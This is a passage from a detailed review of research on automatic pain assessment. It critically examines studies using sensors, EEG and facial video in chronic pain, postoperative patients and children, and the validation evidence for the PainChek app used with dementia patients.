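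Another team is now recruiting hospital patients with active cancer for a new database. Decentrialz's *Developing a Multimodal Cancer Pain Database to Support AI-Based Automatic Pain Assessment*, a trial listing, describes a pain group, who are in hospital because of pain, and a comparison group, who report a pain score of 0 and are there for chemotherapy. This brings the label much closer to the moment of recording. But the groups will probably also differ in how ill they are and which drugs they take, and a model could learn those differences. Recording the pain group again once treatment has relieved their pain would help to separate the effects of pain from those other differences.

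### Pulse and temperature at home

Body signals might reveal chronic pain better than faces do if the pain keeps the body aroused while the face stays still. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested this with a home-made "pain meter", a set of cheap sensors in a headband, neck pillow, wristband and finger cuffs. *Preliminary study* (Cheng, Ly and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 12 people with various kinds of chronic pain. The researchers asked them to record themselves twice a day for two weeks, sitting still for ten minutes and rating their pain before and after, and collected 183 recordings. The ratings ran from 0 to 9, a wider range than laboratory visits would have given, because people did not have to travel on their worst days.

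The researchers first fitted a separate model to each person, using features such as pulse wave width and forehead and finger temperature. They measured success with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when predictions rise and fall with the ratings by the same amounts and near 0 when the two are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.46 and 0.75 for 5 of the 12 people, and the approach did not work for the other 7.

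Even the five successes need some caution. Participants supplied about 15 recordings each on average, and the researchers tried every combination of three pulse sensors for each participant, then selected among them. With so few recordings, one combination may do well by luck. The researchers compared their results with those from shuffling the pain scores 1,000 times, but this check accounts for that luck only if it repeats the search on every shuffle.

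A single model for all 12 people reached an intraclass correlation of 0.58. The test left out one recording at a time, so the model had nearly always trained on other recordings of the same person. If one participant usually rates their pain 2 and another 7, a model that can tell them apart by the shape of their pulse, which changes with age, can score well by predicting 2 and 7 without detecting any change in either person's pain. The participants were aged 21 to 65, so their pulses probably differed a good deal. The model also overestimated low pain and underestimated high pain, as models trained on weak signals commonly do.

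Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overfit and that the model needs testing on new people. Until someone does that, the 0.58 result is weak evidence of how the device would perform on anyone other than the 12 participants.

*Multimodal insights into diverse pain experiences* (Toktay, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger collection, with recordings of brain waves, sweat, pulse and skin temperature from 93 people who had a headache, menstrual pain, pain in the back, neck or waist, or no pain. Nobody induced these everyday pains. But each person belongs to only one group, so a model could again learn to recognise types of people. For example, it could identify the menstrual pain group by detecting women of a certain age.

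### Brain waves at rest

The largest test of body signals in chronic pain uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Exploring Electroencephalography for Chronic Pain Biomarkers*, Bott, Turgut and colleagues (2026) used resting recordings of 623 people with chronic pain from five countries to predict how strong each person said their pain was. Earlier work on these recordings had linked pain to the connections among brain networks, but the link explained little of the difference between people. Bott and colleagues wanted to know whether this was because of the models or the signal.

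They therefore tried 72 configurations, from simple models with hand-picked features to large neural networks pretrained on other EEG data. The predictions correlated with the pain ratings at between −0.02 and 0.15. A conventional model of brain connections gave the best result, so the newer networks brought no improvement. At a correlation of 0.15, a prediction is on average only about 1% closer to the actual rating than guessing the group's mean.

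The researchers then used the same recordings to predict each person's age and reached a correlation of 0.53. This makes it less likely that noisy recordings or crude models explain the weak pain result, because either should have made age hard to predict as well.

Pain ratings are less exact than age, and errors in them would lower the correlation even if the brain signal were good. But for a true correlation of 0.5 to shrink to 0.15, about 91% of the variation in the ratings would have to be error, a figure few people who work with them would accept. A more serious limit is that age has a large and well-known effect on EEG, so detecting it does not prove that the same models would detect a faint signal, though such a signal would be of little use to a doctor comparing two patients. Bott and colleagues similarly conclude that resting EEG is unlikely to give a useful measure for comparing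 pain between people.

Everyone in this study had chronic pain, so the result concerns how strong the pain was. It doesn't show whether EEG can separate people with chronic pain from people without it.

### A normal reaction to new pain

Another approach is to stimulate the nervous system and test whether it responds differently in people with chronic pain. According to one theory, the brain and spinal cord have become oversensitive in many of these people, a state called central sensitisation. If so, their responses to repeated heat should fade less than other people's, and a short heat test might reveal the condition.

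In *Novel neurophysiological evidence for preserved pain habituation across chronic pain conditions* (2024), De Schoenmacker, Costa Marques and colleagues tested this on 93 patients in Zurich and 60 healthy people. The patients had low back pain, nerve pain after a spinal cord injury, or complex regional pain syndrome, a severe and lasting pain that usually affects one limb. Each person received two blocks of 16 to 20 brief heat pulses on a pain-free part of the body, typically the back of the hand. The researchers recorded the person's pain rating after each pulse and the electrical responses of the brain and of the sweat glands in the palm.

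None of the three faded less in the patients than in the healthy group, even in patients with clinical signs of central sensitisation. The patients' responses began later, by 23 milliseconds in the brain and 100 milliseconds in the skin, perhaps because of slight changes in their nerves or because their brains were damping the signal. Such small differences between group averages would not help to classify an individual, since sweat responses take seconds to develop and vary from one pulse to the next.

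People with chronic pain seem to react to a new, brief pain much as healthy volunteers do, so a model trained on BioVid might recognise heat pain in them too. But their reaction to the heat reveals very little about their chronic pain.

### Why lasting pain may leave little to measure

Models of laboratory pain detect responses to sudden changes, such as a grimace or a burst of sweat, and those of Ricken and colleagues already did worse when the pain lasted a minute. Pain that has lasted for months produces few such responses. People cannot grimace all day, and they have reasons not to show pain. Ordun and colleagues cite work in which patients on chemotherapy believed that "good patients" do not complain.

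The remaining signal is a level, such as a slightly faster pulse or a more tired face, and levels differ between people for many other reasons. Suppose one patient's resting pulse is 62 when her pain is 3 and 68 when it is 7. Another patient is less fit and has a resting pulse of 80 without any pain. A model that compares their pulses will wrongly rank the second patient as being in more pain, although the first patient's pulse does follow her pain.

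The argument for following one person over time is that comparing patients with themselves removes the differences in age, fitness and anatomy that hide the signal when different people are compared. Bott and colleagues suggest this as the more promising use of EEG, but their study did not test it. The Santa Barbara results give it some support, since individual models worked for 5 of the 12. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study of sickle cell disease in which body signals predicted pain scores within individuals, though that disease causes attacks of pain, which provide changes that steady pain lacks.

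The American cancer recordings could provide a test, because patients sent many videos with a fresh pain rating each time. Ten of the first 29 patients sent at least 20. But six of those ten had reported no pain in the month before they joined, so their ratings may hardly have varied. A fair test would train a model on a patient's first weeks, try it on later ones, and compare its results with those from simply repeating the patient's usual rating. Testing on single held-out recordings would be too easy, because the model may have trained on another from the same day.

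A model that tracks one patient could mistake the effects of drugs, infections or a progressing cancer for a change in pain, because these also change the pulse and the face over weeks. Like the personalised models of heat pain, it needs the patient's own ratings to begin with. It also needs pain that goes up and down, because it cannot learn what a change in pain looks like from someone whose pain is 7 every day.

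## Pain after surgery

Pain after surgery is easier to study than chronic pain because it has a known cause, it usually eases within hours or days, and most patients can rate it while a sensor is recording. *Multimodal Pain Recognition in Postoperative Patients* (Subramanian, 2025) cites an estimate that 80% of patients have pain after an operation and that three-quarters of those rate it moderate or worse. Recognizing this pain automatically is difficult because surgery and the drugs given with it also change the face, pulse and skin of patients who are comfortable.

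### The recovery room and the clock

Tarkhan and colleagues tested their webcam system on 50 patients in Babol, Iran. A physician who could not see the system's scores asked each patient to rate their pain 1, 5, 10, 15 and 30 minutes after they reached the recovery room. Across the 250 pairs of scores and ratings, the two correlated at 0.74.

Much of that agreement could come from the passage of time. The average rating fell steadily from 6.12 at one minute to 2.82 at half an hour. A program with no camera that gave every patient the average rating at each time point would have reached a correlation of about 0.70, based on the published averages and spreads. Comparing patients at the same minute removes this effect, and the published differences between the two scores imply a correlation of about 0.5 at each of the four later time points. The camera did add information, but it accounted for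 only about a quarter of the variation between patients at the same time point.

Tarkhan and colleagues compare their correlation of 0.74 with the 0.22 that the EDi Pain model reached among emergency patients, and suggest that their adjustment to each patient's resting face may explain part of the difference. But emergency patients arrive at different times with different complaints, so their pain does not follow a shared downward trend that would raise the correlation.

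The adjustment is questionable because these patients hurt most when they arrived. If a patient was already grimacing in the first five seconds of video, the adjustment would record the grimace as normal.

The researchers also excluded three patients who rated their pain above 7 and received an opioid, because opioids can dull facial expression. Such patients are the most important for a pain monitor to detect, and the system still missed more than half of the severe ratings that remained. It is also unclear whose ratings served as the label, since the methods describe the patient's own rating, while the discussion refers to a physician's rating and calls it subjective.

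In a published comment, Dabbagh and Madadi welcome the study but warn against treating the score as a measure of what the patient feels. Leftover anaesthetic, drowsiness, nausea and anxiety can alter a patient's expression after surgery. They want future trials to test whether such a system changes care, for instance how soon patients get pain relief, how much opioid they receive and how long they stay in the recovery room.

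### iHurt: sensors on the ward

iHurt combines electrodes on the chest and face with a wristband that measures skin conductance and pulse. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used it on 25 patients aged 23 to 89 who were in hospital after surgery. The patients did light physical activities and rated their pain from 0 to 10 as they did so. The researchers dropped three patients because movement had spoiled the signals. They dropped two more who wore the wristband on the arm with the drip, where rashes and itching made the skin readings unreliable.

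Subramanian reports leave-one-subject-out results for the remaining 20. Each model had to separate a baseline from one of three pain levels. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 50%.

| Signal | Ratings 0–3 | Ratings 4–6 | Ratings 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | 82.1% | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Facial muscles | 86.0% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| Skin conductance | 79.2% | 82.9% | 75.0% |
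| Breathing, estimated from the pulse | 84.6% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
| All four | 82.1% | 86.1% | 75.0% |

Severe pain was the hardest to recognise after surgery, whereas in BioVid the strongest heat was the easiest. Subramanian attributes the difficulty to a shortage of examples. Patients reported a pain level of 10 only four times, compared with more than 80 reports of level 4. Combining the signals gave exactly the same scores as using the heartbeat alone.

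The results for the mildest category are suspiciously good. This category includes ratings of 0, so some of the data that the models separated from "baseline or no pain" also came from patients who reported no pain. Subramanian does not explain how the researchers recorded the baseline. If they recorded it while patients were at rest, the models may have detected physical activity, which changes breathing, heartbeat and muscle tension whether or not it hurts.

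The scores are also the best the researchers found. For each signal, they could combine three kinds of features, two window lengths, four ways of treating scarce labels and four classifiers, giving 96 versions. With 20 patients, some versions will do well by luck, and nobody has tested the best ones on new patients.

### Photographs of 1,189 patients

*Artificial intelligence to evaluate postoperative pain based on facial expression recognition* (2022) reports an earlier test of a simpler method on a much larger group. The researchers used 2,810 pictures of 1,189 patients, taken before and after surgery and each labelled with the patient's own pain rating. On 120 test pictures, their neural network gave the exact rating 53% of the time, while choosing at random among the 11 possible ratings would be right 9% of the time. Thirty-three nurses who also judged pain from faces gave the exact rating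 15% of the time. They recognised 17% of the cases that patients had rated 7 or higher, compared with 78% for the network.

The network's average error was 2.4 points. If 53% of its answers were exactly right, the others must have been wrong by about five points on average. By comparison, always answering 5 would give an average error of 2.7 if the ratings were spread evenly over the scale.

This pattern is unusual. A network that estimated pain from expression should mostly miss by a point or two. If its training data included some of the same patients or rooms as the test, it would be exactly right about those and far off on the rest. The researchers call the test pictures external, which counts against such an overlap, but it would be worth ruling out before anyone relies on the comparison with nurses.

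### The bed and the chair

Xu describes a study in San Diego that showed how a change of room can cause a pain classifier to make errors. Researchers filmed 143 children who had had their appendix removed. At each of three visits, someone pressed on the site of the operation for ten seconds while a camera recorded the child's face, and the child rated the pain. Ratings of 4 or more counted as pain. The first two visits took place in hospital, where the child lay in a bed with the head end raised. The third was about 25 days later in an outpatient room, where the child sat in a reclined chair and had almost no pain.

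All 251 pain videos therefore came from the hospital, while the painless ones came from both places. The researchers coded facial movements with a commercial program, iMotions, and with a trained human coder. They then trained classifiers on pain videos from the hospital and painless videos from the outpatient room. The table gives the area under the curve (0.5 is no better than guessing) for children the classifier had not seen, first with painless videos from the outpatient room and then with those from the hospital.

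| How the facial movements were coded | Painless videos from outpatient room | Painless videos from hospital |
|---|---|---|
| By software | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| By a person | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| By a person, eight pain-related movements only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| By software, then converted to resemble human coding | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The software appeared far better than the human coder until the test used only hospital videos. Its estimates of facial movement depend on head angle and lighting, so a cheek filmed from below under a ward lamp can produce different numbers from the same cheek filmed upright, even if the muscle has not moved. Because pain and the hospital bed always went together in training, the classifier could score well by recognising the bed. It was then likely to misclassify a comfortable child in the same bed as being in pain.

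Human coders allow for the angle and the light, so their coding changes less between rooms. Human coding still lost 0.12, partly because the distinction was harder to make in hospital. Most of the children who counted as pain-free there had rated their pain 2 or 3, while nearly all of those in the outpatient room had rated it 0. Telling a 3 from a 4 is harder than telling a 0 from a 6, whoever codes the face. If this is the main reason for the human loss, the remaining 0.23 of the software's loss of 0.35 comes from the room.

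Adding painless hospital videos to the training data raised the software's hospital score only to 0.61. Converting its output to resemble human coding worked better. On 70 further children whom nobody had coded by hand, the converted version scored 0.72 in hospital, compared with 0.67 for the unconverted version. Even the converted version ranks a child in pain below a pain-free child more than a quarter of the time.

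Xu, Susam and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automated Pain Detection in Children Using Facial and Electrodermal Activity*, recorded 42 children with a camera and a skin conductance sensor. They trained classifiers on painful recordings from the first hospital visit and painless ones from the outpatient room, then tested them on eight painful and eight painless recordings from the second hospital visit. The video classifier was right half the time, recognising six of the eight painful recordings but also classifying six of the eight painless ones as pain. The skin conductance classifier was right 75% of the time.

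Lighting and camera angle don't affect a skin sensor. The researchers also used the ten seconds before and after the pressure, so each recording contained its own comparison. But with 16 recordings, each one changes the result by about six percentage points, so the 75% is a rough figure.

The review *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception* describes a postoperative model in adults in which head posture and the position of facial points predicted severe pain better than action units did, with an area under the curve of 0.85 to 0.96. Patients in severe pain may well hold their heads differently, but they may also lie flatter because their operation was larger or more recent. A model that uses posture could detect either the pain or these differences in surgery.

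### Before the operation and after it

In *Automated pain detection using facial expression in adult patients*, Tan, Du and colleagues (2025) used a network that discards the picture and keeps only the movement of several hundred points on the face. Its accuracy was about 0.92 on 200 adults who were having surgery or other procedures. That figure is informative only if no patient's clips were in both the training and test sets.

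Some of the same researchers made that separation when they adapted the network to children. Fabila, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vision-Based Sensing of Paediatric Pain Using 2D-Facial Landmark Trajectories*, filmed 125 children aged 6 to 17 at a Singapore hospital while they sat, stood up, stood and walked, once before surgery and once after. On one-second clips from children it had not seen, the network had an area under the curve of 0.994 and was 97.2% accurate, compared with 83.3% for always answering "no pain".

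The labels come from nurses who watched the videos and scored each child's face, legs, activity, crying and consolability. Any score above 0 counted as pain. Although the children could speak, Fabila and colleagues used observers' scores because they wanted the network to recognise visible behaviour. Pain was mild, with typical scores of 0 or 1 after surgery, and 78% of the operations were circumcisions. The staff who scored the children on the spot differed by about half a point on average, which matters because the cutoff for pain lies between 0 and 1.

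The before-and-after design allows the same shortcut as the bed and the chair. Eight activities for 125 children would make 1,000 clips, close to the 971 that the researchers labelled, so about half must date from before surgery, when the children were typically free of pain. A network could label these clips painless because the child did not look groggy. But that shortcut would work for at most about 60% of the painless clips, and the network correctly labelled 97% of them. It probably does reproduce the nurses' judgement of mild discomfort in this group. The study had almost no teenagers in severe pain after major surgery, so it is unclear whether the network would recognise their pain.

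### Injections for chronic pain

For *ReMiX-MAE*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a phone to film 36 patients during ordinary treatment at an American pain clinic, shortly before and after an injection, at their first and final visits. The patients rated their pain immediately after each video. They had not had surgery, but had chronic pain involving the nerves that control blood flow and sweating. Still, the study tests facial video under the conditions that postoperative systems would need, with clinical pain and a fresh self-report.

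The model first learns from videos of faces, unrelated to pain, recorded with ordinary, heat-sensing and depth cameras together. It then uses an ordinary camera alone. In leave-one-subject-out testing, it assigned 19 of 64 videos (29.7%) to the correct one of five pain levels. Always choosing the most common level would have been right for 16 videos (25%). With three levels, the model scored 45.3%, compared with 43.8% for always choosing the most common level and 46.9% for a simple model based on action units.

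The researchers obtained these figures after removing the eight recordings in which facial activity and self-report disagreed most, which should have made the task easier. Before the removal, the correlation between a video's average PSPI and the patient's rating was −0.07. Bi and colleagues noticed that talking raised the PSPI of some people who reported little pain, while others who reported severe pain barely moved their faces.

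The team also trained a model on BioVid's heat pain data and retrained only its final layer on these patients, but it performed near chance. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a model trained in the laboratory works in the clinic, though the small number of patients would limit any model.

Before-and-after recordings can also be used to test whether a system detects that pain has eased. Bi and colleagues counted a fall of at least three points as relief. Their model was correct in 66.7% of pairs, compared with 50.0% for an older model. The accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with a total of 18 pairs, which would make the difference three pairs.

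### What surgery does to the signals

Painkillers show the problem best because they change both the pain and the measurements. For *The impact of analgesic on EMG and other biosignals*, researchers at Ulm University Hospital recorded 38 patients continuously for an average of about 23 hours each after surgery. They compared the minute before each dose of pain medication with a minute recorded five minutes after it. Facial muscle activity and sweating decreased, the heart slowed and the fingers became warmer, with the largest effect in the facial muscles. The researchers concluded that it was time to build a prototype.

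Pain relief would produce such changes, but so could an opioid in someone without pain, since opioids cause drowsiness and slow the heart. The comparison did not use patients' ratings, so it cannot separate relief from sedation. Five minutes is also early for a drug taken by mouth to act, and some of the change may reflect patients settling down after a nurse's visit.

Suppose a man who has taken an opioid still rates his pain 7, but his face is slack, his pulse is slow and his hands are dry. A model trained on patients without opioids would give him a low score, and staff who trusted it might hold back the next dose.

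Other features of hospital care cause the same difficulty. Fabila and colleagues name fear, agitation, medication and fever as influences on children's body signals. The table also includes others that follow from ordinary physiology.

| What surgery adds | Signal it disturbs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids | Face, breathing, pulse | Weaker expressions, slower breathing and heartbeat |
| Sedatives and leftover anaesthetic | Face | Slack muscles and closed eyes; closed eyes raise the PSPI |
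| Blood loss | Pulse, finger temperature | Faster heartbeat and cooler fingers, which can resemble pain |
| Fever | Pulse, breathing, sweat, skin temperature | Changes that can last for hours without any change in pain |
| Anxiety | Sweat, pulse, face | Arousal and frowning that can resemble pain |
| Heart drugs such as beta blockers | Pulse | A slow heartbeat that rises less when pain does |
| Drugs that dry the mouth and airways | Sweat, pulse | Dry skin and a faster heartbeat |
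| Oxygen masks and breathing tubes | Face | Hidden nose and mouth, or a mouth held open |

Some of these influences do not affect facial expression. In *Machine learning model of facial expression outperforms models using analgesia nociception index*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) compared models in 155 patients after stomach surgery. The facial model predicted pain better than vital signs or an index based on heart rhythm, with an area under the curve of 0.93. But a mask or tube covers much of the face, and patients who need one often cannot speak. Combining signals helps only when something disturbs one signal but not the others, and a large dose of opioid affects nearly all of them.

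Hospitals treat severe pain quickly, which leaves few examples of it for training. In *Application of deep learning-based facial pain recognition model for postoperative pain assessment*, a team in Zhengzhou, China, describes the shortage of good clinical data and reports using images of simulated pain alongside those of patients.

The other problem is the delay between the pain rating and the sensor recording. In these studies, a researcher usually took the rating at the bedside within seconds of the recording. The iHurt team accepted only ratings within 10 seconds of a window as true labels, and used other models to estimate labels for the remaining windows for training. Routine hospital records are timed much less precisely. If a nurse notes a 7 at 2:00, gives morphine at 2:05 and the sensor data come from 2:20, the label describes pain that may have gone. Nearly all the signals would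 look calm, and a model trained on many such pairs would learn to associate calm signals with severe pain.

### New patients or a new hospital

The iHurt, San Diego and Singapore researchers all tested their models on patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data, so even results on new patients do not show how the models would perform with different cameras, lighting and drugs. Tarkhan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent group. Fabila and colleagues started from a network trained on adults but retrained it on children, so their result does not show how well the adult version would work on children without retraining.

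In *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)*, Cascella, Esposito and Muzio (2025) reviewed 25 studies and found little external validation. They credit a multicentre study by Heintz and colleagues with external validation. Heintz and colleagues trained software to detect nociception from video around the time of surgery. EDi Pain's test on emergency patients changed both the setting and the kinds of pain.

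Bi and colleagues also tested their model on the UNBC-McMaster shoulder archive after training it only on their own clinic's patients. It chose the correct pain level, out of five, 28% of the time. Always choosing the lowest level would be right about 38% of the time, because patients rated their pain 0 or 1 in 77 of the archive's 200 clips.

Drug protocols alone could cause a similar loss after surgery. Every patient in Babol received paracetamol near the end of the operation. Those under general anaesthesia also received fentanyl, a short-acting opioid, at the start, and at most one small extra dose during long operations. In a hospital that uses longer-acting opioids, patents in the recovery room would look sleepier than Babol's patients with the same pain rating, and a system adjusted to Babol's patients would probably score their pain too low.

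## Nursing home residents with dementia: the PainChek app

Many nursing home residents with advanced dementia cannot rate their own pain the way most of the surgical patients did. The Australian company PainChek sells a phone app of the same name that helps care staff assess these residents' pain. Unlike most systems tested on volunteers or surgical patients, it is already in everyday use. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* draws on 2,125,022 assessments that nursing home staff in Australia, New Zealand and the UK carried out on 89,230 residents between February 2018 and June 2023.

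### Nine items from the camera, 33 from the carer

Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018) describe the assessment in *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*. A carer points a phone at the resident's face for three seconds, and software checks the video for nine action units, adding a point for each one it detects. The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the resident's voice (9 items), movement (7), behaviour (7), activity (4) and body (6), and each "yes" adds another point. The assessment takes about a minute. The app classes a total of 0–6 as no pain, 7–11 as mild pain, 12–15 as moderate pain and 16–42 as severe pain.

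Suppose a carer helps Edith, an invented resident, from her bed to a chair. The software detects a lowered brow, tightened eyelids and parted lips, for 3 points. The carer ticks two items for voice, three for movement and two for behaviour, for 7 more. Edith's total of 10 means mild pain, as would the carer's 7 points alone. Two more ticks from the carer would have raised the total from 10 to 12, which means moderate pain.

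The software's analysis of the face contributes at most nine points, so it cannot produce a rating above "mild pain" without the carer's answers, which can produce any category on their own. A good result for the total score is therefore weak evidence that the software analyses faces well.

Six of the nine action units also appear in the PSPI formula. The other three are pulled lip corners, a mouth stretched sideways and parted lips. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022) gives raised cheeks with pulled lip corners as the expression of joy, so a resident who smiles broadly with parted lips could score 3 of the 7 points needed for mild pain. The app also ignores the strength of each movement, so a slight frown counts as much as a deep one.

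Some of the carer's items are also not specific to pain. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tested the app in London hospitals. Their paper, *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, lists six items that require knowledge of the person over the past week, including resisting care, prolonged resting and an altered sleep pattern. Pain can cause all of these, but so can dementia itself. A resident who shows all six for other reasons scores six points, one below the threshold for mild pain.

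### How much the camera contributes

Atee and colleagues analysed 22,194 assessments of 3,144 Australians with dementia, carried out by 389 trained staff during their normal work. The average total was 5.0 points, with 1.2 of them from the face and the rest, about three-quarters, from the carers.

The researchers report that certain facial movements predict a high pain score. When the software detected a sideways stretch of the mouth, the odds of moderate or severe pain were about four times higher. But each facial movement adds a point to the score it is supposed to predict, which guarantees some association. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, between the facial movements and the carer's 33 items alone, and found a weak link. Each extra facial movement was associated with 0.23 more points from the carer, so a face showing all nine would be associated with only about two more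 points than a face showing none. For five of the nine movements, the carer's median score was 3 whether or not the software had detected the movement.

The link may be weak because the camera detects pain that carers overlook, which would make it a useful addition, or because it often detects smiling, talking and tiredness instead. Nobody checked these residents' pain independently, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers could at least test whether the face reading affects the result in the American study described below, by setting every face score to zero and seeing whether agreement with the reference falls. However, PainChek's published results cover only the total score.

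The carer's part of the score also depends on who fills it in. After adjustment for other factors, nurses gave an average total of 9.9 and dementia consultants 12.5. Averages for individual homes and care programmes ranged from 7.2 to 19.5, though the highest is a rough estimate. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between residents, since consultants probably see the most difficult cases.

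### The American study and its reference

Researchers testing the app in the United States compared it with the Abbey Pain Scale, a one-minute form from 2004. An observer rates six things from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe): vocal sounds, facial expression, body language, behaviour, physiological changes such as a fast pulse, and physical changes such as injuries. A total of 3 or more means pain, 8 or more moderate pain and 14 or more severe pain.

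PainChek and the Abbey Pain Scale overlap heavily, since observers use both to assess voice, body and behaviour. The developers also set the app's category boundaries to match the Abbey categories as closely as possible. Agreement between the two therefore shows mainly that observers with similar checklists reach similar conclusions.

A systematic review, *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, found limited evidence overall for the Abbey scale. Brett and Severn, who reviewed PainChek for Canada's health technology agency in 2023, note that British guidelines describe the Abbey scale as widely used but recommend two others.

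The company gives the study's results in *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, part of PainChek's American user guide. The researchers enrolled 104 residents of five nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York, and analysed data from 103. All had moderate to severe dementia and, in their caregivers' judgement, could not reliably report pain. In each of up to ten weekly sessions, two raters assessed the resident at the same time, once at rest and once after movement. One used the app and the other used the Abbey scale. Neither rater knew the other's result, earlier results or what the study coordinator had recorded about the resident's condition.

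The main measure was the agreement rate, the share of the Abbey rater's assessments in a given category that the app put in the same category.

| Category | Agreement rate | 95% confidence interval | Target | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% | 88.7–96.8% | Lower end of interval above 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | Lower end of interval above 73% | No |
| Moderate | 75% | 65.4–86.8% | Agreement rate above 73% | Yes |
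| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | Agreement rate above 73% | Yes |

The app missed its target for mild pain, and it would also have missed the easier target set for moderate and severe pain, because 69.1% is below 73%. Under the rule for mild pain, the app would have failed at all three levels. The easier target had a practical purpose, since few residents had severe pain and a small group gives a wide interval however good the tool is. But it also makes the passes for moderate and severe pain weaker evidence, and the company itself warns of uncertainty about the app's ability to assess severe pain.

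A nurse at the bedside needs the reverse figure, how often the Abbey rater agreed with the category the app gave. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 75.5% for no pain, 89% for mild, 82.8% for moderate and 38.3% for severe. So in about one in four cases where the app showed no pain, the Abbey rater had recorded some. Most of that pain was probably mild, given how many mild cases the app put in other categories. When the app showed severe pain, the Abbey rater had usually chosen a lower category, though Mak and colleagues attribute this to the small number of severe cases. They conclude that the app performs on a par with the Abbey scale. Two of the five researchers, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeff Hughes, work for PainChek.

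### The same resident assessed twice

The researchers also measured test-retest reliability, using a correlation for which 1 means perfect repetition. The app scored 0.73 and the Abbey scale 0.59. The app probably did better partly because its yes-or-no questions are easier to answer the same way twice than the Abbey scale's ratings from 0 to 3. Some of its items also change slowly. If Edith sleeps badly this week, she will probably sleep badly next week and score the same point again, whether or not she is still in pain.

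Even with a reliability of 0.73, the app gave the same category both times in only 66.7% of pairs. Among residents it first placed in "no pain", 82% stayed there, compared with 56% for mild pain, 53% for moderate pain and 25% for severe pain. In 2018 the developers, all shareholders in the company, reported a test-retest reliability of 0.90 from a study of 34 residents.

For severe pain, the app agreed with the Abbey rater 83.3% of the time and with its own earlier result 25% of the time, though small numbers make both figures rough. Two raters assessing a resident together hear the same groan, so they agree. By the second assessment, the pain may have eased, or the resident may be in just as much pain but quiet. Agreement at a single moment shows that both raters noticed the same behaviour, but not whether pain caused it. The systematic review found the same pattern for the Abbey scale,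 with reliability of 0.75 to 0.88 between raters but only 0.66 to 0.68 for the same rater on different occasions.

A reference scale that gives inconsistent scores on repeat measurement limits what any comparison with it can show. Suppose Edith's pain is steady, but the Abbey rater gives her 7 one week and 8 the next, which moves her from mild to moderate. An app that measured her pain perfectly would give the same category both weeks and be marked wrong once. If two scales measure the same thing and their random errors are unrelated, the correlation between them cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With the American figures, the limit is √(0.73 × 0.59), or about 0.66.

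PainChek makes a version of this argument, suggesting that the Abbey scale's limited reliability may have contributed to the low ends of the app's confidence intervals. That may well be right, but a noisy reference only means that the app might be better than its results. The two raters' errors may also be related. If Edith cries out because being lifted frightens her, both raters record pain, and their shared mistake counts as agreement. The developers' two Australian studies found correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 between the app and the Abbey scale, well above 0.66. Either pain really changed between assessments, which would make the reliabilities look too low, or the raters shared errors like this one.

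The study enrolled only people who could not reliably report their own pain, so neither tool could be checked against what the residents felt.

### A separate test in London hospitals

Sampson and colleagues, who work at universities and hospitals, tested the app on 63 patients with dementia on wards for older people. One researcher used the app and two observer scales for advanced dementia, the Abbey scale and PAINAD, while a second used the app independently.

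At rest, the app and the Abbey scale gave the same category 60.0% of the time, which Sampson and colleagues call substantial agreement. But the Abbey scale showed no pain in 36 of the 63 patients, so a tool that always gave a result of "no pain" would have matched it 57% of the time. The app detected pain in 14% of assessments at rest, while the Abbey scale detected it in 43% of patients and PAINAD in 40%.

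The app's raw scores agreed with the other scales better than its pain categories did. Its score had a correlation of 0.76 with the Abbey score at rest, 0.53 with PAINAD at rest and 0.79 with PAINAD after movement. The app ranked patients in roughly the same order as the other scales but needed much more visible behaviour before it classed them as being in pain. Its developers set the category boundaries in nursing homes, and these may be too high for hospital patients, most of whom had been living at home. Staff are likely to act on the category, so a boundary that is too high can leave pain untreated even if the ranking is good.

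Two researchers using the app on the same patient at rest chose the same category 78.3% of the time, but about 75% agreement would be expected by chance because the app showed no pain in 86% of these assessments. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 at rest and 0.42 after movement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one category dominates, so Sampson and colleagues also calculated an alternative measure, which was 0.76 at rest. Leaving out the six items about the past week raised agreement at rest to 86.7%.

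They also compared the app with a comfort scale that covers symptoms such as breathlessness. People with higher pain scores tended to be less comfortable, with a correlation of −0.56 at rest. The app's correlation with PAINAD at rest was equally strong, so its score may partly measure discomfort of any kind. Sampson and colleagues nonetheless judge the app valid and reliable for hospital patients with dementia. They write that comparison with self-report was not possible, although 24 of the 62 patients whose dementia they graded had only very mild or mild dementia.

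### Residents whose faces the camera cannot read

The American study excluded people who could not fully or partly show facial expressions. PainChek's user guide has broader exclusions. According to PainChek's *Introduction*, staff should not use the video analysis on residents whose faces move less because of facial palsy, injury, stroke, Parkinson's disease or multiple sclerosis. They also should not use it on residents with severe depression, anxiety disorders or schizophrenia, because the illness or its medication can alter expression. Residents must also be awake and conscious.

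Many nursing home residents have at least one of these conditions, and strokes and Parkinson's disease can cause dementia. The agreement rates apply to the remaining participants, who were also less racially diverse than the American population.

The video can fail for other residents too. PainChek's *Warnings and Cautions* lists poor light, a hidden face, too much movement, and agitation or distress. This is a problem because a resident in severe pain may well be agitated and unable to keep still. In such cases, the carer can score the face by hand. The carer then scores all 42 items, so the app is a digital checklist without artificial intelligence.

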